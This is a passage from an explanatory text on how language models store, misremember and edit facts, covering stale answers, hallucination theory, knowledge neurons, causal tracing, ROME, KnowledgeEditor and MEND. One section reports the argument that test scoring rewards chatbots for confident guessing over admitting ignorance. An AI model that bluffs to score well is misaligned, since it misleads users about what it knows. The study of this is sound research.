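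With single-token answers, all 11 models scored about the same. Margatina and colleagues attribute this to the test, which consists almost entirely of unchanged facts. When they allowed answers of up to five tokens, later models did gradually better. On facts that had just changed, results varied from model to model, but scores often peaked for the quarter in which a model's training text ended and fell for the next quarter.

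A third method measures the probability a model assigns to the correct answer by hiding the answer's tokens one at a time. Lower scores mean a more probable answer. The median score fell from about 35 for the first model in the series to about 21 for the last. But the last model did equally well on facts from every quarter, including those from 2019, so its better score could come from training on more tweets overall and is only weak evidence that it learned which facts had changed.

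Italy's change of prime minister is more informative. Mario Draghi replaced Giuseppe Conte in February 2021. On the query for the head of Italy's government, Margatina and colleagues obtained these scores for the two names:

| Tweets up to the end of | Conte | Draghi |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 3.8 | 33.3 |
| March 2021 | 3.5 | 22.7 |
| June 2021 | 3.5 | 25.7 |
| September 2021 | 3.8 | 23.8 |

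Draghi's name became much more probable in the quarter when he took office, but Conte's remained far more probable even after seven months of tweets from Draghi's time in office. This is consistent with the effect of mixing old and new text, but it is not conclusive. Margatina and colleagues warn that a model may prefer one name to another simply because its words are more common. The change in Draghi's score over time is therefore more reliable evidence than the gap between the two men's scores.

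These results also suggest that adding fresh text to the training data may raise the probability of a new fact, but not enough to make it the model's answer. How best to retrain a model on fresh text is a separate problem.

### Common names and errors in the text

Some wrong answers concern facts that never changed. McCormick asked BERT-large which city General Sherman captured at the end of his March to the Sea in 1864, and the model answered Atlanta instead of Savannah. Sherman had taken Atlanta earlier that year, so the name fits the topic and probably appears near Sherman's in many texts. When asked who beat the Carolina Panthers in Super Bowl 50, BERT-large answered "dallas steelers" instead of the Denver Broncos. It filled the two masks separately, and the result mixes the names of two well-known teams, the Dallas Cowboys and the Pittsburgh Steelers.

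Neither fact had changed since the training text was written, so a new edition of Wikipedia would contain the same correct answers, and BERT might well make the same mistakes after training on it. A model that has learned little about a subject gives most of the probability to names that are common in similar sentences, as happened with the wrong developers for JDK.

The same effect can occur when a new president has just taken office. For years, the predecessor's name has appeared near "White House", "administration" and "executive order", as well as in sentences that state who is president. So the text favoring the old name may amount to more than the 600 sentences in the invented example.

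The training text can also be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that large text collections often contain factual errors, which models can repeat. The frequency derivation shows that the effect of an error depends on how common it is in the text. If nine sources give a person's correct birthplace and one gives a wrong one, the correct place still has the largest share. If the only source is wrong, the model sees only the wrong answer. A popular misconception may have a larger share than the correct answer, even though many texts correct it. Kalai and colleagues add that later training, of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot, reduces errors from such misconceptions.

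### Facts too rare to learn

A president's name appears very often in training text, whereas most people's birthdays appear rarely or never and cannot be inferred from the rest of the text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

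Their explanation begins with a model trained on text that contains no errors at all. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. One can use the model to judge statements by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Now test this judge on a mixture, half of it valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half errors picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

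err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error, and err_judge is the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong.

The judge can fail in two ways, and both imply errors in what the model generates. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes produce it. If it rejects many valid statements, the model has given them very little probability. The missing probability must have gone to errors, unless the model has put too much on the statements that the judge accepts.

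δ measures the last possibility. It is the gap between how often accepted statements occur in the text and the total probability the model gives them. Ordinary training keeps δ small because, whenever there is a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense, like a weather forecaster whose predictions of rain match the share of days it rains.

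For birthdays, |V|/|E| is only 1/364, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If the text never gives someone's birthday, the judge cannot distinguish the right date from the others. So err_judge is high for such people, and the model must often produce wrong dates.

How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing, which one can estimate from the facts that appear exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the birthdays in a collection occur only once, there are probably many others that the collection just missed. Let sr be the number of birthdays that appear exactly once, divided by N, the number of birthday statements in the text. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 99%,

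err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question, 364. If sr is 20% and N is 100 million, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model would then get at least 18% of birthdays wrong, even though its training text had no errors. The result does not depend on the transformer design or on predicting the next word, so one would expect something similar for a model like BERT, which did badly on LAMA's birth dates.

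The bound does not explain why a model names the wrong president. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, found no statistical reason for a model to make errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training text. Both papers also assume that the text is free of errors. A changing fact breaks that assumption, because the text can contradict itself even if every sentence was correct when it was written.

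The bound also doesn't explain why the answer sounds certain. A calibrated model that has no information about a person's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. A user can see such low probabilities in BERT's output. A chatbot usually prints one date without showing the probabilities, although, unlike BERT, it could reply "I don't know."

Chatbots often guess when they don't know an answer, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They argue that developers who train their models to do well on such tests will train them to guess.

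Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence level t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing a birthday becomes a very bad bet.

The statistical part of this argument is stronger than the part about tests, because it is a theorem whose assumptions fit birthdays well. Kalai and colleagues also show that current scoring rewards guessing, but they do not measure how much of the guessing in any particular chatbot comes from it. They say that such errors aren't inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never make them, though it would be a poor model of language.

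### Chatbots in 2025

Models newer than BERT have the same problem. Reuters reported in January 2025 that Meta AI, the chatbot in Meta's apps, was still naming Joe Biden as president after Trump's inauguration. That answer had been correct until a few days earlier. Web search can prevent this kind of error if the chatbot runs a search and uses the results.

In August 2025, the technology site The Register tried gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two models whose weights OpenAI had just released. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's open LLMs can't believe that Trump is president*, which quotes the original report, the model answered that Biden had won the 2024 election and "remains the sitting president as of August 2025", and that the official vote counts confirmed this. On other attempts it refused to answer, or warned that the election took place after its knowledge cutoff.

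According to OpenAI's description of its *gpt oss* models, the cutoff was June 2024, when Biden was president and running for re-election. He withdrew in July. It was therefore outdated to say that Biden is president, but he never won the 2024 election, and no text from before the cutoff could have reported the vote counts. The model filled the gap with a plausible guess, much as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday.

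The Register could not reproduce the error on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which has the same cutoff, so old training text cannot be the whole explanation. A model that lacks a fact can still answer that the question concerns a time its training data doesn't cover, as the smaller model did on some attempts.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, made what looks like a much older model's mistake. A forum post, *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, put that question to the model and asked for a one-word answer, which was "Yes". Replacing Obama with George Washington, or December with another month, made no difference. The model also answered that mammoths were still alive in December.

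According to the post, undated text may be a cause. People who write "in June" online usually mean the most recent June, but a model can't identify which June that was without the date of the text. The post also gives a reason to doubt this explanation. The older GPT-4o usually answered such questions as a person would, and there is no obvious reason why its training text should have been better dated.

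Several commenters thought the wording caused the error. An instruction to answer in one word prevents the model from asking which year is meant, and a question with no context looks like one from a history exam. One of the post's results supports them. When asked whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100%, but only 20% when the date was 12 December. The attack on Pearl Harbor was on 7 December 1941, so the date alone seems to have suggested the year.

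On that reading, GPT-4.1 was answering whether Obama had been president in some December, so its "Yes" does not show that it would name Obama as the current president. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, more often replied "Unclear" or "Year?". One commenter could not reproduce the odd answers in the Claude app, which includes the current date in the instructions it gives the model before each conversation.

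## Where in the network a fact is held

Editing BERT to correct its answer about the president requires choosing which weights to change. Most of the search for the right weights has focused on the feed-forward layers.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that a feed-forward layer works like a memory with many entries. Each entry has a key, which detects a pattern in the input, and a value, a vector that the layer adds to its output when the pattern is present. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in self-attention.) The layer's formula stays the same, but with the matrix products written as a sum:

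FFN(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ + bᵢ) vᵢ + b₂, summed over every neuron i

The key kᵢ is column i of W₁, the value vᵢ is row i of W₂, bᵢ is entry i of b₁, and f is the max function or BERT's smoother version of it. Each key and its value make up one neuron, whose activation is f(x · kᵢ + bᵢ). BERT-base has 3,072 neurons in each block, or 36,864 in all.

Suppose x is the vector at the blank in "The capital of Ireland is ___", and one neuron's key points in nearly the same direction as x. Their dot product is then large, so the layer adds the neuron's value v multiplied by a large number a. If the network scores each word w by comparing the final vector with a vector e_w, and later blocks don't alter what was added, the score of w changes by about a(v · e_w). A value that points towards the vector for "Dublin" therefore makes "Dublin" more likely.

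The formula shows only that a feed-forward layer could store facts in this way. Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles to predict the next word. They picked 160 neurons at random, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were usually surface features, such as text ending in "substitutes", and in the upper layers they were more often topics, such as TV shows.

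The values were harder to interpret. In the lower ten layers, a value's top word almost never matched the next word in the text that most strongly activated its key. In the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but low if each neuron is expected to hold one answer. A typical piece of text activated 10 to 50% of the neurons in a layer, and the layer's prediction came from adding hundreds of them together. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron.

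### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons in BERT-base that matter most for a particular fact. They considered only the neurons at the blank. Let P(a) be the probability of the right answer when one neuron has activation a and the model otherwise runs as usual, and let ā be the neuron's normal activation. Its score is

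score = ā ∫ P′(αā) dα, with α going from 0 to 1

This method, called integrated gradients, raises the activation gradually from zero to its normal level and adds up the effects on the answer. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. Substituting a = αā gives

score = P(ā) − P(0)

so the score is the amount of probability that the right answer would lose if that neuron alone were switched off.

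A high-scoring neuron may have more to do with the wording or grammar of the query than with the fact. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues scored every neuron on several wordings of each fact, taken from ParaRel. They kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score for at least 70% of the wordings. They then adjusted the 70% threshold for each relation until each fact had two to five neurons left on average.

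The method identified an average of 4.13 neurons per fact across 27,738 facts. This small number is partly a result of how the method was set up, so it is not evidence that BERT needs only four neurons for a fact. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Most of the identified neurons were in BERT's top layers.

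Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so zeroing would take a probability of 60% to about 43%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose the most active neurons, zeroing their activations lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.3%. The score selects neurons whose removal makes the right answer less likely, so the drop from zeroing is unsurprising, and doubling is a somewhat more independent test.

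In a test on sentences from the web, the two neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", with "Dublin" hidden, but only 1.27 on a sentence calling Dublin Ireland's most iconic destination. The neurons seem to respond to more than the two names appearing together, although this example was hand-picked.

Dai and colleagues then used the neurons to edit facts. They subtracted the vector for the old answer from each neuron's value and added eight times the vector for the new one:

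vᵢ′ = vᵢ − e_old + 8e_new

The new answer came first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none after changing the same number of random neurons. In another 14% of cases, some other word replaced the old answer in first place. The neurons clearly affect the answer, but changing about four of them usually isn't enough to replace it.

### What each layer of BERT reveals

BERT normally produces an answer only after its last layer. Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, trained a separate output stage for each of BERT-base's 12 layers, leaving BERT's own weights unchanged, and ran the LAMA queries on every layer.

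Accuracy rose slowly through the lower layers and much faster after layer 8. For about 15% of the relations in T-REx, accuracy roughly doubled in the last layer. But some right answers appeared in earlier layers and then disappeared. For "Rocky Balboa was born in ___", layer 10 gave "Philadelphia", which had dropped to 26th place by the last layer. The last layer was wrong on 18% of the T-REx facts that at least one layer got right, and on about a third of such facts from LAMA's other sources.

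Some of these extra answers are probably luck, since a fact counts as found if any of the 12 layers produces the right answer. The new output stages also have about 24 million weights each and were trained on Wikipedia text, so some of the knowledge may come from them. A right answer at layer 10 shows that the information has reached the blank by then, but not that the weights of layer 10 hold the fact.

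Wallat and colleagues ran the same test on versions of BERT that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of examples. They called a fact forgotten if some layer of the original BERT gave the right answer but no layer of the fine-tuned version did, and learned in the reverse case. The table gives both as a percentage of the facts the original BERT got right, averaged over LAMA's four sources. SQuAD is itself one of those sources, and MS MARCO is a much larger collection of passages for web search.

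| Fine-tuning task | Forgotten (%) | Learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in SQuAD passages | 55 | 16 |
| The same, with unanswerable questions added | 53 | 19 |
| Ranking MS MARCO passages | 35 | 17 |
| Filling blanks in MS MARCO passages | 42 | 31 |
| Filling blanks in SQuAD passages | 24 | 22 |

The fine-tuned models stayed close to the original BERT up to about layer 6 and differed mainly after that. The question-answering models may still hold some of the seemingly forgotten facts in their weights. They had become worse at filling blanks in general, even with newly trained output stages, so filling blanks may no longer reveal those facts. That explanation doesn't work for the two models fine-tuned on filling blanks, which lost many facts even though both were better than the original at filling blanks in ordinary Wikipedia text.

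### Tracing a fact through a next-word model

Meng, Bau and colleagues developed a different method for next-word models, called causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It takes a query such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___", where the answer is Seattle, and runs it three times.

The clean run processes the query normally and saves the vector at every position after every layer. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so that the model loses much of the information about the subject. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), this cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The restored run uses the same noise but puts back the vector from the clean run at one position and one layer, and the later layers continue from there. If "Seattle"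 becomes likely again, the restored vector carried information that the model needed for the answer.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which adapts the method to newer models that fill in masked tokens as BERT does, expresses the effect as a percentage of the lost probability:

recovery = 100 × (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector to its original value, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. This token is the first position where a next-word model has the whole name available.

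The vector at layer 15 contains everything earlier layers have added, so this result alone doesn't show which part of the network supplied the information. When Meng and colleagues restored only the outputs of feed-forward layers at the last subject token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for self-attention. When they kept the feed-forward outputs at that token corrupted, restoring a vector from the clean run no longer helped in the lowest layers but still helped in the higher ones. Keeping the self-attention outputs corrupted had no similar effect.

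*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) concludes that feed-forward layers in the middle of GPT-2 XL recall facts about a subject when processing the last token of its name, and that self-attention in later layers copies the relevant information to the end of the query. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in the larger GPT-J.

Dai and colleagues found most of BERT's knowledge neurons in the top layers, not the middle ones. This may conflict less than it seems to with the findings of Meng and colleagues, because Dai and colleagues examined only the blank, whereas the strongest middle-layer effects in GPT-2 XL were at the subject. Meng and colleagues also found strong effects in the last layers at the end of the query, where a next-word model produces its answer.

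### Whether location guides editing

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to design ROME, an editing method that changes one feed-forward matrix in a middle layer. ROME's success seemed to confirm that they had found where facts are stored. Hase and colleagues tested this claim on individual facts. If the claim is right and tracing locates a fact at layer 17, editing that layer should work better for that fact than editing a layer where tracing finds little.

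They took 652 facts that GPT-J got right and used ROME to replace each with a false one, trying nine different layers. Their measure of success was how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Editing success averaged 99% at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J. But facts that tracing located more strongly at that layer were slightly harder to edit there, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing strength and success. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

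ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. They therefore also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident in it. In these tests, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most on an artificial task in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is also how tracing works.

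Hase and colleagues' tentative explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and only some happen to do so. Each layer adds its output to a running total. If layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the score for "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 that adds 8 to the score for "Paris" can still change the answer. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact, so much of their account is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result. But the result removes one of the main arguments for that account, since an edit can succeed at a layer where the fact was never stored.

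Tracing may still help with choosing a token position, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens, as tracing suggests. But Hase and colleagues' results give no reason to trace each fact before editing it. A better way to choose a layer is to try several on a sample of facts and use the one that works best. Hase and colleagues tested only short English queries on two next-word models, so the same may not hold for BERT.

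### Whether the neurons hold knowledge

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised a more basic objection. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures ___ horses", where BERT should prefer "those" to "that". The method found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. It found the plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". By the usual measures, these grammar neurons were about as localised as the neurons for facts, and were in the same top layers.

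Suppressing the plural neuron made words such as "these" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often appears before plural nouns but can describe a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. Suppressing the neurons they found reversed BERT's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. They argue that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, and that the same applies to facts.

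ROME showed similar limits. After it was used to change GPT-2 XL's answer for whom to see about a toothache from "dentist" to "lawyer", the model still gave "dentist" for "tooth pain".

The grammar result doesn't rule out stored facts, because a network could use the same machinery for both. If many neurons contribute to each answer, as Geva and colleagues found, one would also expect a low rate of reversed answers. The toothache example is harder to answer, because whatever ROME changed was tied to one word and not to the idea behind it. By Petroni and colleagues' minimal definition, the model does know the new fact, since it gives the right object for the query. Niu and colleagues expect more than that, as does anyone who wants to use the edited model.

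Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about the limits of tracing but draw a different conclusion. Hase and colleagues suggest that understanding a model better may not always help people change it. Niu and colleagues attribute the problem to a narrow focus on feed-forward layers, and expect that a fuller account including self-attention would help.

### What single neurons do

Researchers had also long doubted whether single neurons mean anything. In one well-known image model, the same neuron responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a layer's activations down into a larger set of features. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly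 as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than autoencoder features.

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the essay puts the share of neurons with one main job at about 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that a model needs only a small share of its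 neurons for any one token.

The reply from inneratom-ai concerns that last finding. In tests on 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold. There may therefore be a great many neurons to check, even if each one is easy to understand.

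The most relevant evidence for editing comes from Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests that a fact is spread across many neurons but that people can still interpret its parts.

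A neuron that makes one word more likely can contribute to many facts. In Llama 3.1, a next-word model with 8 billion weights, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that makes "John" more likely both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Weakening the neuron to change one answer could weaken the other. Similarly, a neuron that makes "Obama" more likely as the current president might also help a model name the president who signed the Affordable Care Act, an answer that should stay the same.

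## Editing a fact by further training

The most direct way to correct BERT's answer about the president is to train it a little more on sentences that give the new name. The training program computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A few steps on one sentence are usually enough to change the answer at its blank. But the loss measures only BERT's answer on that sentence, so the same steps can change other answers too.

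### Fine-tuning BERT within a bound

Zhu and colleagues measured this damage on the 34,039 T-REx facts in LAMA. They changed 32 of the facts by replacing each object with another from the same relation. For example, the birthplace of the dancer Natalie Lowe might change from Sydney to London. They trained BERT on Wikipedia sentences with the new object as the target, such as one describing Lowe as "a professional dancer from ___". They then tested it with LAMA's template, "Natalie Lowe was born in ___". Their accuracy on changed facts therefore measures something closer to generality than to reliability.

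As released, BERT-base got 28.9% of these facts right. Fine-tuning on the original T-REx sentences raised this to 50.5%. Zhu and colleagues then trained the model on the changed facts alone, choosing the weights θ to

minimise (1/m) Σ L(x; θ), summed over the m sentences about changed facts

where L is the usual loss at the blank. Training only the last of the 12 blocks got 82.5% of the changed facts right, but accuracy on all the others fell from 50.5% to 1.1%. The first block gave 77.5% and 0.4%, and the sixth gave 77.5% and 15.1%. Freezing eleven blocks out of twelve was clearly not enough protection.

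Ideally, the training would also keep the loss on the other facts from rising by more than a small amount δ:

(1/n) Σ [L(x′; θ) − L(x′; θ₀)] ≤ δ, summed over the n sentences about other facts

Here θ₀ stands for the weights before the edit. Checking this condition means running the model on more than a million sentences, so Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a bound on the weights themselves:

|θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ| ≤ δ for every weight i

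The loss varies continuously with the weights, so small enough changes to them should leave the other answers nearly as they were. After each training step, the program checks whether any weight is more than δ from its starting value and, if so, moves it back to the nearest edge of that range. If δ is 0.002, a weight that started at 0.050 and has reached 0.057 goes back to 0.052.

With this bound, a model whose last block was trained got 77.8% of the changed facts right and 43.4% of the rest. The second figure is far better than 1.1%, but it is still a drop of 7.1 points. Across 34,007 facts, that means losing about 2,400 right answers to make about 25 successful edits.

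The choice of δ sets the balance between the two accuracies. Zhu and colleagues give three values for BERT-base as released, with changes to the first block only:

| δ | Changed facts right (%) | Other facts right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 28.9 |
| 0.001 | 15.6 | 27.8 |
| 0.002 | 58.1 | 23.5 |
| 0.004 | 71.3 | 17.7 |

If δ is too small, the weights cannot change enough to produce the new answers. As δ grows, the result approaches that of unbounded training. The first doubling of δ in the table raises accuracy on the changed facts by 43 points and lowers it on the others by 4, while the second raises it by 13 and lowers it by 6. Zhu and colleagues tried several values of δ and kept the one with the highest average of the two accuracies, which gives 32 changed facts as much weight as 34,000 others. Someone who mainly wants to preserve the model's other facts would choose a smaller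 δ and accept more failed edits.

Results were worse with more facts. With 512 changes, the first block was best, at 72.9% on the changed facts and 21.1% on the others. The last block, which had been best for 32 facts, gave 69.9% and 14.7%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of a single block. The same 7 million or so weights must produce 16 times as many new answers, and a δ large enough for that also allows more change in the model's other answers.

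An obvious remedy is to include unchanged facts in the training. Zhu and colleagues put equal numbers of changed and unchanged sentences in every batch, but this made little difference for 512 facts. By the time the training had gone through the changed sentences ten times, it had covered only about a tenth of the unchanged ones. When they drew sentences at random from the whole collection, BERT-base got only about half of the changed facts right, much the same as for other facts. They found a similar trade-off in a model that keeps some of its facts in a separate memory.

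### Learning to edit

De Cao and colleagues objected that the size of a change to the weights poorly predicts its effect on the answers, since even a tiny change can alter many outputs. They instead constrained the outputs directly, and learned from many practice edits which changes to the weights have the right effect.

The idea of preparing for edits in advance comes from Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, who trained the model itself to be easy to correct. At each stage of training, their program makes a trial edit with up to ten gradient steps. It then computes

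L_base + c_edit · L_edit + c_loc · L_loc

The first term is the model's ordinary loss. The second is zero if the trial edit succeeded, and the third measures how far the edit changed the model's predictions on other inputs. The edited weights depend on the starting weights, so training can adjust the starting weights until trial edits succeed and have little effect on other predictions.

On a small image classifier, this roughly halved the average change in the error rate after an edit, from 1.77 to 0.86 percentage points, and the error rate before editing stayed at about 6.3%. It also more than halved the loss of quality from editing a German-to-English translation model. But training the image classifier took about 2.5 times as long, and the method has to change the model before anyone has an edit to make. De Cao and colleagues considered this impractical for large pretrained language models.

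They left the model as it was and trained a second network, KnowledgeEditor, to produce the edit. Its input is the query, the model's current answer and the desired answer. For each weight matrix W in the model, it produces a change

ΔW = s · (A ⊙ G + B)

where G is the gradient of the loss for the new answer and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrix A rescales the gradient, B is added to it, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that can switch the change off. A and B would be enormous if the network had to produce every entry. Instead, it builds each one from two vectors, a column and a row, whose products fill the matrix.

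KnowledgeEditor learns by making practice edits. Its training minimises the loss on the new answer, subject to a limit m on the change to other predictions:

Σ Σ p(c | x′, θ) log [p(c | x′, θ) / p(c | x′, θ′)] ≤ m, summed over other queries x′ and answers c

Here θ′ is the edited weights. For each query, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives every answer the same probability as before and grows as the old and new distributions differ more. The program estimates the total from a sample of queries. Whenever KnowledgeEditor gets more than 90% of the practice edits right, the program multiplies m by 0.8, so the limit gradually tightens.

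De Cao and colleagues tested this on a BERT-base fact-checker, which judges claims true or false, and a question answerer based on BART, a model of similar size that can generate text. Each edit to the fact-checker reversed a verdict. The question answerer had given "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and an edit changed this to "Windhoek". The table gives reliability, locality and generality in percent. Generality was measured on machine-made rewordings.

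| Method | BERT: rel. | BERT: loc. | BERT: gen. | BART: rel. | BART: loc. | BART: gen. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100 | 99.4 | 42.2 | 98.7 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100 | 87.0 | 95.6 | 100 | 67.6 | 97.8 |
| Bounded fine-tuning, all layers | 100 | 94.1 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 95.6 | 76.4 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.8 | 98.1 | 82.7 | 94.7 | 98.7 | 86.5 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with rewordings | 98.5 | 98.6 | 95.3 | 94.1 | 98.6 | 91.2 |

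Fine-tuning only the first layer of the fact-checker changed almost no other verdicts, but the new verdict usually didn't carry over to rewordings. Fine-tuning every layer fixed this but changed 13% of the other verdicts. KnowledgeEditor did well on all three measures once its practice edits included rewordings.

The evidence only partly supports the objection to bounding the weights. On the fact-checker, Zhu and colleagues' method was about as good as the basic KnowledgeEditor on everything except locality, where it was 4 points behind. It did clearly worse on BART, where it made only about 81% of the edits. Stronger support for the objection comes from a version of KnowledgeEditor that De Cao and colleagues trained to keep the weights, rather than the outputs, close to the original. It left only 45% of the fact-checker's other verdicts unchanged, while choosing between the two possible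 verdicts at random would leave about half unchanged.

Reversing a verdict is also an easier edit than naming a new president, because a verdict has only two possible answers. The method did not carry over well to larger models, as the earlier GPT-J result showed.

### MEND and the shape of a gradient

Mitchell and colleagues designed MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) for those larger models. It is also a network that turns a gradient into an edit, but it uses a simple fact about gradients.

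Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector u by a weight matrix W, giving z = Wu. The loss depends on W only through z, and each entry of z is

zᵢ = Σ Wᵢⱼ uⱼ, summed over j

The weight Wᵢⱼ therefore affects only zᵢ, and changes it at the rate uⱼ. If dᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with zᵢ, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = dᵢ uⱼ

So the whole gradient is d uᵀ, the outer product of two vectors. For example, if u = (1, 2) and d = (3, −1), the gradient has rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2). A text with several tokens gives one such product per token, and the full gradient is their sum.

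This makes the editing problem much smaller. The first feed-forward matrix in a BERT-base block has 2.4 million entries, so even a plain linear map from one gradient of that size to another would need more than 5 trillion weights. The vectors u and d together have only 3,840 entries. MEND's network takes these two vectors and produces two new ones, ũ and d̃, which give the edit

W′ = W − α d̃ ũᵀ

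with a step size α that MEND also learns. The same formula suggests why an edit affects other queries. If a different query gives the layer an input v, its output becomes

W′v = Wv − α d̃ (ũ · v)

The change is proportional to the overlap between ũ and v. In ordinary fine-tuning, ũ is u, so the update affects any query with a similar vector. MEND can learn a ũ that overlaps more with rewordings of the edited query than with unrelated queries.

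MEND's network starts out returning u and d unchanged, so at first its edits are ordinary gradient steps. Each round of training uses a practice edit, a reworded version of the edited query and a randomly chosen other query. The training loss is

0.1 × (loss on the new answer to the rewording) + (KL divergence on the other query)

Mitchell and colleagues report that this takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion weights. The table shows how often the edited models gave the new answer, averaged over the original query and its rewordings. For GPT-J, the edits changed how the model continued a passage, and the "rewordings" were shortened versions of that passage.

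| Model | Weights | Fine-tuning (%) | KnowledgeEditor (%) | MEND (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base fact-checker | 110 million | 76 | 95 | over 99 |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | 58 | 3 | 88 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 80 | 1 | 88 |
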